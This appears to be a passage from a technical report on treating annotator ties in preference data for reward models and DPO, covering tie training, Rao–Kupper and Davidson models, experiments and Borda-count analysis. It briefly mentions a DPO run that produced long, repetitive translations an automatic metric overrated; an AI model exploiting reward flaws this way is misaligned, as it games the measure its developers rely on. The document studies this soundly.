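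Two model reports from October 2026 describe pipelines in which ties rarely arise. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated four responses to each prompt, scored them with an AI judge and paired the best with the worst. It kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also paired the best response with the worst, using models of very unequal ability. On a five-point scale, 97.9% of its 245,898 pairs differed by at least two points. This avoids noisy labels but gives the reward model few examples of differences that don't matter.

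These two reports concern AI judges, and much less is public about how companies treat ties reported by human annotators. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He names the two HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preference data for models.

Direct comparisons between dropping ties and half credit are also scarce. *RENEW* (2026) includes one, for models that learn to predict what happens in simple puzzle games. Two predictions tied when they were equally far from the truth, so the meaning of a tie was clear. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties with a target of 0.5 cut the error of a standard method from 0.115 to 0.086, but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The effects were inconsistent across three games, and most were within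 the margin of error. The results are weak evidence about chat models because the games had no majority of indifferent annotators and no disagreement about values.

### Adding ties on purpose

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., ICML 2026) argues that developers should add ties to their training data. In its method, *tie training*, developers collect pairs of responses with equal true value and add them to the ordinary comparisons. Each pair can be added once with a randomly chosen winner, or twice, with each response winning once. Neither version requires changing the DPO loss.

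The purpose is to reduce a model's reliance on *spurious features*, which correlate with better responses in the training data but do not make them better. Length is a common example, and a model that relies on it will make mistakes when the longer response is worse.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of quality and length. In a tied pair the qualities are equal, so any reward gap $g$ must come from the weight on length. With random labels, the average loss on the pair is

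$$\ell(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+e^{-g}) + \log(1+e^{g})\right]$$

This is the half-credit loss, and it is smallest when $g = 0$. The weight on quality has no effect on this pair, so if the two responses differ in length, $g$ is zero only when the weight on length is zero.

Random labels on tied pairs shrink the gap between the two rewards, because the loss has a larger gradient when the model's prediction is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the model scores the longer response 2 points higher. A label that favours the longer response pushes the gap up with a gradient of 0.12, and one that favours the shorter response pushes it down with a gradient of 0.88. When both labels are equally common, the average push is 0.38 downwards. This push fades as the gap closes, so extra ties don't make the model reward shorter responses over longer ones.

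Moya and colleagues also derive how much the weight should shrink, assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features and that gaps stay small. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, and let $k$ be how much more the spurious features vary within ties than within ordinary pairs, measured as a ratio of variances. In a simple symmetric case, the new weight is at most this fraction of the old one:

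$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)k}$$

With 30% ties, the weight falls to about 32% of its former size when $k = 5$, but only to 70% when $k = 1$. Ties therefore help most when the two responses are equally good but look very different.

Under the same assumptions, Moya and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO generally puts some weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data. However, enough data will bring the weight on length to zero if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and respond only to quality, and the model being trained can measure quality perfectly. This also requires that length and quality don't always move together. The problem arises when annotators are swayed by length, or when quality is hard for the model to measure and length is an easy substitute.

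### The hotel experiment

The paper's main language-model test is of the second kind. Moya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, descriptions of two hotels and asked which suited a traveller better. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on its value but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data (0.99).

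The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary comparisons. They then trained other versions with added ties, which made up 30% of the larger training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, those details still followed the small difference in value, so they differed little between the two hotels. The researchers tested the models on data that kept, removed or reversed the training correlation between irrelevant details and value.

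| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22 points when the correlation was reversed and didn't lower it when the correlation was kept. The extra training data can't account for all of the gain, because the same number of non-informative ties helped much less. In a separate test that varied the number of ties, making them 10% of the data gave about half the improvement of making them 50%.

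The model with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. If it still relied on the irrelevant details, it should have done worst on the reversed test, so at least some of its remaining errors must have another cause.

### Finding pairs that are really equal

Equal pairs were easy to find in the hotel experiment because it had a formula for true value. No such formula exists for a legal explanation or a reply to a grieving user, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building ties at scale is an open problem. They found that near-ties also work, as long as the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious differences. Developers who suspect a particular feature could also create a tie by rewriting a response to change only that feature, for example by making it longer without adding content.

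Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take this approach in a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*. They alter a preferred response while trying to keep its quality the same, then pair the altered version with the original. They keep the pairs with the largest gaps in learned reward, because the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores as equal. Selecting ties this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, but used fewer ties.

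*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always labels the less favoured style as the winner of a tie, with a weight chosen to cancel the other style's average advantage in the ordinary comparisons. This removes the average bias only if the developers choose the weight correctly. Labelling ties at random needs no calibration, but it leaves the bias in the ordinary comparisons.

The ties that companies now discard might seem an obvious supply of equal pairs. But annotators report that two responses seem equal, which may not mean that they are. Suppose annotators overrate a response by $c$ units of quality for each extra unit of length. They will then report a tie when the longer response is worse by just enough to offset this bias:

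$$\Delta q = -c\,\Delta l$$

Here $\Delta q$ and $\Delta l$ are the differences in quality and length. Training on the tie pushes the reward gap, $w_q \Delta q + w_l \Delta l$, towards zero, which it reaches when $w_l = c\,w_q$. The reward model then overrates length exactly as much as the annotators do. Training on ties can therefore stop the reward model from relying on shortcuts that the annotators ignore, but not on shortcuts that also mislead the annotators.

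Using people's ties also means trusting them about which differences matter. If the reward model has already learned to penalise B for misnaming the community, it will score A much higher. That gap and the 90 reported ties would make this pair look ideal for selective tie training, but training on it would teach the reward model that the community's name doesn't matter.

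## Reward models that give ties their own probability

A tie-aware model extends Bradley–Terry by giving ties their own probability, so developers can train on ties as annotators reported them instead of dropping or converting them. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first of the two standard versions in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the second in 1970. Each adds a tie parameter that controls how common ties are. In the running example of a hundred annotators (nine for A, one for B, 90 ties), the value of this parameter matters more than the choice between the two models.

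### The Rao–Kupper model

Suppose that A's reward exceeds B's by $d$, and that an annotator perceives this gap with a random error that follows a logistic distribution. If the annotator picks A whenever the perceived gap is positive, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper add a threshold $\tau$. The annotator picks A if the perceived gap is above $\tau$, picks B if it is below $-\tau$, and reports a tie if it lies in between. The win probabilities become

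$$P(A) = \sigma(d - \tau), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d - \tau)$$

and the tie gets whatever is left. Writing $\theta = e^{\tau}$, that remainder simplifies to

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

When $\theta = 1$, the threshold is zero and ties never happen. When $\theta = 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If A's reward is instead higher than B's by 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25%. Ties are most common when the rewards are equal, and their probability is then $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$.

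This model suits annotators who cannot see small differences. It fits less well when an annotator reports a tie for another reason, such as having no opinion.

### The Davidson model

The threshold changes the odds between the two kinds of win. With $\theta = 3$ and a gap of 2, A wins about 16 times as often as B, whereas under Bradley–Terry it would win $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often. Davidson's model keeps the odds at $e^d$ however many ties there are. It then makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

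$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Since the three probabilities must add up to one, the win probability for A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}$$

and the formula for B has $e^{-d/2}$ on top. The tie parameter $\nu$ is zero when ties never happen. With $\nu = 1$, equal responses again tie half the time, and in general their tie share is $\nu/(1+\nu)$.

Under Rao–Kupper, $\log P(\text{tie})$ is $\log P(A) + \log P(B)$ plus a constant, so for a fixed threshold a tie has the same effect in training as one full win for each response. The square root in Davidson's formula halves the two log-probabilities, so a tie has the effect of half a win for each.

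### How a tie pulls the gap towards zero

In both models a tie is most probable when the gap is zero, so training on one shrinks the gap. The size of the pull is the slope of the loss. For Rao–Kupper, the slope of $-\log P(\text{tie})$ is

$$\sigma(d+\tau) - \sigma(\tau - d)$$

and for Davidson it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{d/2} - e^{-d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}$$

Both are zero when $d = 0$, so a tie on a pair that the model already scores as equal changes nothing. At a gap of 2, a tie pulls with strength 0.67 under Rao–Kupper with $\theta = 3$, 0.23 under Davidson with $\nu = 1$, and 0.38 under half credit. Wins push in the other direction, and the fitted gap is where the two balance.

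A larger tie parameter weakens the pull of each tie, because the model then expects many ties even between unequal responses.

### Fitting the hundred annotators

With one pair of responses and a free tie parameter, each model can match the three observed shares exactly. Let $a$, $b$ and $t$ again be the shares who prefer A, prefer B and report a tie. Davidson's odds give the gap at once:

$$d = \log\frac{a}{b} = \log 9 \approx 2.20$$

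This is the same as dropping ties. The 90 ties have gone entirely into the tie parameter, which comes out at $\nu = 15$.

For Rao–Kupper, $P(A) = a$ and $P(B) = b$ give

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)} = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.09 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.91} \approx 1.14$$

with $\theta \approx 31.6$. Here the ties do reduce the gap, but only so far. As ties become more common and the win ratio stays at nine to one, the gap approaches half of $\log 9$, about 1.10, and goes no lower.

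Developers usually fix the tie parameter in advance. Chen and colleagues, who built both models into DPO, set $\nu = 1$ and $\theta = 3$, so that responses with equal rewards tie half the time. The table, calculated for this report, compares the resulting reward gaps with those from the simpler treatments.

| Treatment of ties | Tie share for equal responses | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping ties | – | 2.20 |
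| Half credit | – | 0.16 |
| Davidson, fitted ($\nu = 15$) | 94% | 2.20 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 50% | 0.32 |
| Rao–Kupper, fitted ($\theta \approx 31.6$) | 94% | 1.14 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 50% | 0.17 |

So the tie parameter determines how much the 90 ties reduce the effect of the other ten judgments. If the model gives equal responses a 94% chance of a tie, 90 ties are weak evidence about the size of the gap. If it gives them a 50% chance, no gap produces a tie rate as high as 90%, and the best fit is a gap near zero, where ties are most likely.

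The fitted values come from a single pair, which flatters the tie-aware models. A real dataset has many pairs and normally one tie parameter for all of them, and that parameter reflects the overall tie rate. For any fixed $\nu$, the best Davidson gap is the one at which the model's $P(A) - P(B)$ equals the observed margin as a share of all annotators, $m$. For small gaps this works out as

$$d \approx 2(1+\nu)\,m$$

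The win ratio has dropped out. A 54–46 vote without ties would get the same gap as nine against one with 90 ties, just as it would under half credit. Under Rao–Kupper with a fixed threshold, the corresponding approximation is

$$d \approx \frac{(1+\theta)\,m}{1+t}$$

so ties reduce the gap even when the margin stays the same. With $\theta = 3$, the 54–46 vote gets 0.32 and the running example gets 0.17.

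The tie parameter changes the relative sizes of the gaps as well as their absolute sizes. Developers can rescale every gap by changing $\beta$, the weight that holds the policy near its starting point, but this doesn't undo the relative change. Take a second pair on which 90 annotators prefer one response, ten prefer the other and nobody reports a tie. With Davidson's $\nu = 1$, its gap is 13.7 times as large as the gap in the running example. With $\nu = 15$ it is 4.4 times as large, and if developers drop ties the two gaps are equal.

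A shared parameter also assumes that all annotators are equally likely to miss a difference. Suppose the ten who chose can tell which name the community uses and the 90 can't. A model with a separate threshold for each annotator could give the 90 very high thresholds. Their ties would barely affect the gap, so the result would be close to dropping them. But one label per person isn't enough to estimate these thresholds. Developers would need to see how often each annotator reports ties on many other pairs, preferably on the same subject.

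### How forced choice understates the gap

If ties follow the Rao–Kupper model, removing the tie option distorts the reward. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved this in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assuming that annotators who would have reported a tie pick at random when they have to choose, and that developers fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data.

Half of the ties go to each response, so the learned gap $\hat d$ satisfies

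$$\sigma(\hat d) = P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

Substituting the Rao–Kupper probabilities for a true gap $d^*$ gives

$$\hat d = d^* + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-d^*}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-d^*}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $d^*$. Forced choice therefore keeps the two responses in the right order but makes the gap too small. The error also has a limit:

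$$|\hat d - d^*| \le \log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$$

With $\theta = 3$ the limit is 0.51. A true gap of 2 shrinks by 19%, to 1.61. Smaller gaps shrink by a larger proportion. A gap of 0.5 shrinks by 25%, to 0.38, while a gap of 5 shrinks by only 10%, to 4.50. The shrinkage is far greater in the running example because it has so many ties. If the fitted Rao–Kupper gap of 1.14 is the true gap, forced choice yields a gap of 0.16, about a seventh as large.

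Most gaps in practice seem to fall in the range where this matters. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite earlier work that trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The average gap was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs. With $\theta = 5$, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.58.

How serious the understatement is depends on which tie model is right. If ties follow Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, forced choice with random picks halves every gap exactly. Developers could undo that by halving $\beta$, so with enough data, removing the tie button would do no lasting harm. Under Rao–Kupper they can't, because small and large gaps shrink by different proportions. Developers can't tell from forced-choice data which case applies, because it doesn't record ties.

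Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for existing datasets that have no ties. During training, they treat the model's current gap as the understated one, solve the formula above for the true gap, and put that larger number into the loss. This appears to make the understatement worse, because training settles when the enlarged gap matches the forced-choice data, which leaves the model's own gap smaller than it would be without the correction. For a true gap of 2 and $\theta = 3$, ordinary training would reach 1.61 and the correction, as they describe it, would reach 1.28.

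The correction nevertheless did better than ordinary DPO in their tests. A model with 160 million parameters ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly with $\theta = 5$, compared with 53.3% for ordinary DPO. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected version won 56% of decisive comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 54% when Qwen2 was. These gains probably didn't come from recovering the true gaps.

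### Translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments. Their tie-aware versions of DPO keep its definition of reward and change only the loss. They minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen wins})$ for a clear preference and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tie, using one of the two models above.

The researchers generated all the ties automatically rather than collecting them from people. For translation, they had a model produce eight translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. They treated the two translations with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a model already trained with DPO to find pairs of similar quality. These ties suit the Rao–Kupper model especially well because they were defined by a small difference in score.

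To add these ties to ordinary DPO, the researchers had to record one response as the winner. The table shows results for Chinese–English translation with $\beta = 0.7$ and for summaries with $\beta = 0.3$. The summary figures are win rates against 256 human-written summaries, judged by a separate AI model. "Drift" is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one.

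| Training | Translation score | Drift | Summary win rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear preferences only | 66.7 | 44.1 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, ties added | 66.4 | 13.3 | 58.6% | 4.5 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 66.7 | 8.0 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 | 15.0 | 68.8% | 22.5 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered performance by 0.3 points in translation and 5 points in summarization, and the tie-aware versions avoided this drop. The differences are not large, and with 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three points. In French–English translation, ties hardly affected ordinary DPO, whose best score was 76.5 without them and 76.4 with them.

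Comparing methods at the same $\beta$ can mislead because $\beta$ has different effects across methods. When each method uses its best $\beta$ for summaries, ordinary DPO without ties and the Davidson version both reach 71.5%, while Rao–Kupper reaches 68.0%. The clearer benefit of modeling ties is lower drift. In Chinese–English translation, DPO without ties and both tie-aware versions reached the same best score of 67.1, excluding one DPO run that learned to produce long, repetitive translations that BLEURT overrated. At that score, drift was about 29 for DPO and about 13 for Davidson. Less drift leaves the policy less room to exploit flaws in the reward.

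Training on ties also made the models less likely to strongly prefer one translation in a tied pair. The researchers tested them on 3,980 clear preferences and 3,980 ties held out of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained without ties gave tied pairs an average gap of 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2 because the model had strong preferences, in both directions, between translations that the metric scored as nearly equal. The standard deviation fell to 4.8 when ordinary DPO trained on ties as well, and to 1.3 for Rao–Kupper. The Rao–Kupper model correctly identified 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, whereas DPO without ties identified 33% and 87%.

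### A simpler explanation for the gains

The setting $\nu = 1$ has a property that bears on how to read these results. Davidson's win probability is then the square of a Bradley–Terry probability:

$$P(A) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$$

It is as if each annotator judged the pair twice under Bradley–Terry, with half the gap, and reported a tie when the two judgments disagreed. The loss on a win is $-2\log\sigma(d/2)$, and the loss on a tie is $-\log\sigma(d/2) - \log\sigma(-d/2)$ plus a constant. This is twice the half-credit loss, with $d/2$ in place of $d$, which is why the running example gives 0.32 under Davidson and 0.16 under half credit.

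In DPO the reward gap is proportional to $\beta$, so the Davidson version with $\beta = 0.3$ has the same optimum as ordinary DPO with half credit for ties and $\beta = 0.15$. The doubling of the loss acts only like a larger step size, and the optimiser Chen and colleagues used largely cancels this out.

Their Davidson results are therefore also results for half credit. Ordinary DPO did worse with ties, but in those runs each tie had a single recorded winner, which a large model can memorise. The recorded winners meant little, since reversing all of them for summaries changed the win rate from 58.6% to 60.9%. Developers could get the benefits of the Davidson version at this setting by keeping the ordinary loss and including each tie in both directions, with half the weight on each. This fits with the tie training of Moya and colleagues, which also leaves the loss unchanged. Other values of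 $\nu$ and the Rao–Kupper model have no such shortcut.

### Correct answers and conflicting metrics

Two later experiments by Chen and colleagues define ties differently. For mathematics, they used school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset and had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solves 70.9% of the test problems, answer each training problem eight times. If all eight answers were correct, a random pair of them became a tie. The tie-aware versions then outperformed ordinary DPO, and the researchers attribute this to keeping correct answers correct. That explanation is plausible because ordinary DPO without these ties has no examples from the problems that the model already solves reliably, so it has no training data that would keep the model from changing how it answers them.

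Ties between responses with a known correct answer are probably the most trustworthy in the literature, because both responses can be checked against that answer. But the tied responses are equal only in correctness, and one solution may still be much easier to follow.

In the second experiment, a pair of translations counted as a tie if different metrics ranked the two in opposite orders. The tie-aware versions scored better than DPO on every metric. A tie here means that the metrics disagree, much like the two-to-one votes that HelpSteer3 records as equal. With human annotators, one might strongly prefer the first translation and another the second. A model trained this way learns a reward gap near zero whether the annotators disagree or agree that the two are equal.

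### Ties from equal scores

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, tested a version of DPO based on Rao–Kupper on chat models. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Two responses with the same overall score counted as a tie. For example, two correct answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5 and differed only in wording and format. The standard version of the dataset still lists one of them as preferred.

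The training sets contained 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties. The researchers then measured how often each model ranked pairs correctly on 1,500 pairs without ties from the same source and on a separate benchmark, Reward Bench. TODO was more accurate than DPO on both, but by a few percentage points at most, since the plotted accuracies lie roughly between 70% and 76%.

Not all of this can come from the ties. TODO also beat DPO when the training data had none. In that case the only difference is the threshold, which turns the loss on a clear preference into

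$$-\log\sigma(d - \tau)$$

TODO's margin requires the chosen response to win by a larger gap before the loss becomes small. Other researchers have proposed similar margins without reference to ties, so a fair test of whether training on ties helps would compare TODO with a version of DPO that has the same margin but drops ties.

Guo and colleagues set $\tau = 0.5$, so equal responses tie only 24% of the time, and a tie is never the most likely label, even for two identical answers. In the running example, this threshold gives a gap of 0.11, smaller than the gap under half credit. They report that performance changes little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8, but this is only limited reassurance, because the gap in the running example only moves from 0.09 to 0.14 over that range. The threshold would have to be several times higher for the nine annotators' preference to have much effect.

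### Ties labelled by language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu wanted to test their model on ties reported by people but found too few datasets that included them. Instead, they used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to judge whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 (0.5%) as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Both rates are far below the 10% or more that people report for overall quality when an interface offers a tie button. Qwen also labelled about four times as many ties as Llama, so what counts as a tie depends largely on the labeller.

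The full dataset had so few ties that training on it would have shown almost nothing, so the researchers built smaller sets with a growing share of ties and compared the Rao–Kupper version with ordinary DPO. The Rao–Kupper version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie. Ordinary DPO was easy to beat in that case because it was trained only on arbitrary choices between responses of equal quality. With more realistic mixtures, the outcome depended on which model labelled the ties. When Llama labelled them and Qwen judged the results, the Rao–Kupper version won more than half the time once ties exceeded 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed, possibly because Qwen had labelled too many pairs as ties.

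*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) argues that the difference between two responses in standard datasets is often too small for the labeller to detect, and that forcing a choice then adds noise. Its method lets labellers report ties and includes those ties in training. Policies trained on labels from small models that could report ties did better than policies trained on forced choices by large models or human experts. The paper concludes that respecting a labeller's limits matters more than using a more capable labeller.

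The method also divides ties into "both good" and "both bad". Like Bradley–Terry, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can't use this distinction, because they depend only on the reward gap. Policy training can use it to make both responses in a good pair more likely and both in a bad pair less likely, without preferring either to the other. When both answers misname a community, developers most need to know that both are bad, which a reward gap of zero would not show.

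The comparison with human experts changed both the labeller and the interface, because the experts had to choose and the small models could report ties. The result is good evidence for offering a tie option, but it doesn't show how experts would have done with the same option. Where annotators differ in their values, the small models' ties show which differences those models can detect, which may not be the differences that matter to the people affected.

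## Which voting rule the trained reward follows

With only two responses, all four methods (dropping ties, half credit and the two tie-aware models) give the higher reward to the response that more annotators prefer. They differ only in the size of the gap between the two rewards. With three or more responses, the methods can also rank different responses first. Each response gets a single reward fitted to all its comparisons, so ties between responses A and C can affect whether A ranks above B.

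### Bradley–Terry training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. Let $p(x,y)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $x$ to $y$, counting each indifferent annotator as half. The Borda score of a response is its average share against all $n$ responses:

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_y p(x,y)$$

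A response ties with itself, so $p(x,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The theorem is that $r(x) > r(y)$ exactly when $B(x) > B(y)$.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one reward slightly does not change the loss, which for response $x$ means

$$\sum_y \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_y p(x,y)$$

The left side is the total share of wins the model predicts for $x$, and the right side is the total share $x$ received. Now let

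$$f(t) = \sum_y \sigma\big(t - r(y)\big)$$

This is the total the model would predict for a response with reward $t$. The first equation then becomes $f(r(x)) = n\,B(x)$. Since $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward. Real reward models compute rewards from shared parameters, and this can change the ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training can rank one response above another that every voter prefers, which a Borda count never does.

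Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that annotators compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues assume only that developers draw both responses independently from the same distribution. The Borda score then gives more weight to wins against responses that the model generates often.

The score averages over whichever responses are in the data, so adding near-copies of a response can change the winner. Borda has this weakness, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that reward models will inherit it. Suppose A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. B ranks first with 130 points to A's 120. Now add two paraphrases of B, with annotators reporting a tie between any two versions of it. A now ranks first with 240 points to 230 for each version of B, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

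### How dropping ties changes the winner

Suppose that 100 annotators judge each of three pairs, with a separate group for each pair:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| B and C | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With half credit, A gets 53 points against C and 50 against B, for a total of 103. B gets 60 and 50, for a total of 110. The theorem applies, so B ranks first. Solving the equations with C's reward set to zero gives these rewards:

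| Treatment of ties | Reward of A | Reward of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 0.21 | 0.31 | B |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 0.43 | 0.62 | B |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 0.26 | 0.53 | B |
| Dropping ties | 0.54 | 0.48 | A |

A and B are level against each other, so their results against C decide the order. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 53% against C, less than B's 60%. Dropping ties raises A's share to 80% and moves A ahead, although only ten people expressed a preference between A and C. A would still rank first if four people preferred A, one preferred C, and 95 reported a tie.

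The remaining labels do not rank A first on a Borda count either. B has 110 wins to A's 58, and it wins 55% of its decisive comparisons to A's 53%. The theorem no longer applies because the A–C pair now has a tenth of the weight of each of the other pairs. The function in the proof becomes $100\,\sigma(t - r(B)) + 10\,\sigma(t - r(C))$ for A and $100\,\sigma(t - r(A)) + 100\,\sigma(t - r(C))$ for B. Because these functions differ, more wins need not mean a higher reward.

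Sports statisticians call this strength of schedule. When all teams play each other equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them in the order of their won-lost records, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a familiar result. When they don't, the model gives more credit for wins against strong opponents. Nearly all of A's decisive comparisons are against B, while half of B's are against C, the weakest response. This correction makes sense for a league with an uneven fixture list, but here the decisive comparisons are uneven only because 90 people had no preference between A and C.

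Developers could give every pair the same total weight after dropping ties. That would restore a Borda ranking, but based on shares among people with a strict preference. A's shares would be 80% and 50%, B's would be 60% and 50%, and A's lead would grow.

Dropping ties can rank a response above the Condorcet winner. If B beat A by 51 to 49, B would win both of its head-to-head votes, but A would still have the higher reward, about 0.51 to B's 0.48. Half credit and dropping ties can also choose different winners when the same annotators vote on every pair. If B beat C by 57 to 43 instead of 60 to 40, a single group of 100 people with consistent weak orders could produce all three votes in the table, and the two methods would still disagree.

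### Borda counts that ignore ties

*Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé, 2026) points out that the definition of the Borda rule is ambiguous when voters are indifferent. Siththaranjan and colleagues use two versions. Their theorem gives half credit for ties, but an appendix defines the Borda count by strict wins alone and states that the theorem covers it too, which is correct only when there are no ties.

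If the B–C vote in the example is reversed so that C wins 60 to 40, half credit gives C 107 points, A 103 and B 90. Bradley–Terry training with this credit would correctly put B last. Counting only strict wins gives B 90, C 62 and A 58. B would then rank first, despite losing to C and only drawing with A, because nobody reported a tie in a comparison involving B.

Counting only strict wins also prevents opposite opinions from cancelling out. Suppose one annotator ranks A above four other responses that are tied, and another ranks those four, still tied, above A. A gets four points from the first annotator, and each of the others gets one point from the second. If each tie counted as half a win, all five responses would get four points.

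### What each treatment counts

Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, classify voting rules by the information that determines their results. For a vote with nine for A, one for B and 90 ties, the possible inputs are:

| Information | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Margin | 8 |
| Strict counts: how many prefer each response | 9 and 1 |
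| Weak counts: how many find each at least as good as the other | 99 and 91 |
| Strict counts and the number of voters | 9, 1 and 100 |

Either pair of counts gives the margin, since 9 − 1 and 99 − 91 both equal 8. The strict counts do not show how many people were indifferent, and the weak counts alone do not show how many had a preference. The last row is enough to calculate all the rows above it.

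The half-credit ranking depends only on margins. If $N$ annotators judge each pair, a response that has margin $M$ over another gets $(N+M)/2$ points from that pair, so ranking by total points is the same as ranking by total margin. The sizes of the rewards also depend on $N$.

Davidson's model ranks responses in the same order as half credit, whatever the tie parameter, as long as all pairs share it. The proof is almost the same as for Bradley–Terry. At the best fit, the model's predicted $P(x) - P(y)$, summed over all opponents $y$, equals the total margin of $x$ as a share of annotators. Each difference increases with the reward gap between $x$ and $y$, so a larger total margin means a higher reward. Changing the tie parameter can still change the sizes of the gaps.

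If developers drop ties, the reward depends on strict counts. If they use Rao–Kupper with a fixed threshold, it depends on weak counts, because a tie in that model has the same effect as one full win for each response. The 90 ties therefore turn strict counts of 9 and 1 into weak counts of 99 and 91. If developers fit the threshold to the data, the fit also depends on the number of ties, so the result depends on strict counts and the number of voters.

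Because Rao–Kupper counts each tie twice, pairs with many ties carry more weight. This too can change the ranking. In a variation on the example, A beats C by 25 to 5 with 70 ties, B beats C by 59 to 41, and A and B split their votes 50 to 50. Half credit ranks A first, by 110 points to 109. Rao–Kupper with $\theta = 3$ ranks B first, with a reward of about 0.62 to A's 0.52, because the A–C pair now counts as 170 votes instead of 100 and the extra 70 pull A's reward towards C's.

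Forced choice has the same expected result as half credit if indifferent annotators choose at random. If they tend to choose the longer response, the ranking also depends on how many annotators are indifferent and on which response is longer, and preference counts don't record length.

### Three conditions on how ties count

It is hard to judge directly whether a voting rule should use only margins, so Ding and colleagues show that using only margins is equivalent to satisfying a few conditions about treating voters equally.

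*Preferential Equality* requires that if two voters both rank one option immediately above another, swapping those two options has the same effect on the result whichever voter does it. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, violates this condition. In the paper's example, a Democrat, a moderate Republican and an extreme Republican start with 40%, 28% and 32% of first places. The moderate is eliminated and the extreme Republican wins. If 3% of voters, all Democrats, move the moderate from third place to second, the extreme Republican still wins. If the same number of the extreme Republican's supporters move the moderate from second place to first, the moderate wins.

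Reward training on pairwise labels satisfies Preferential Equality automatically, because a label doesn't record where the two responses stand in the annotator's full ranking. It also doesn't record how strong the annotator's preference is. Ding and colleagues accept that a designer who knows of systematic differences in preference strength might reasonably reject the condition.

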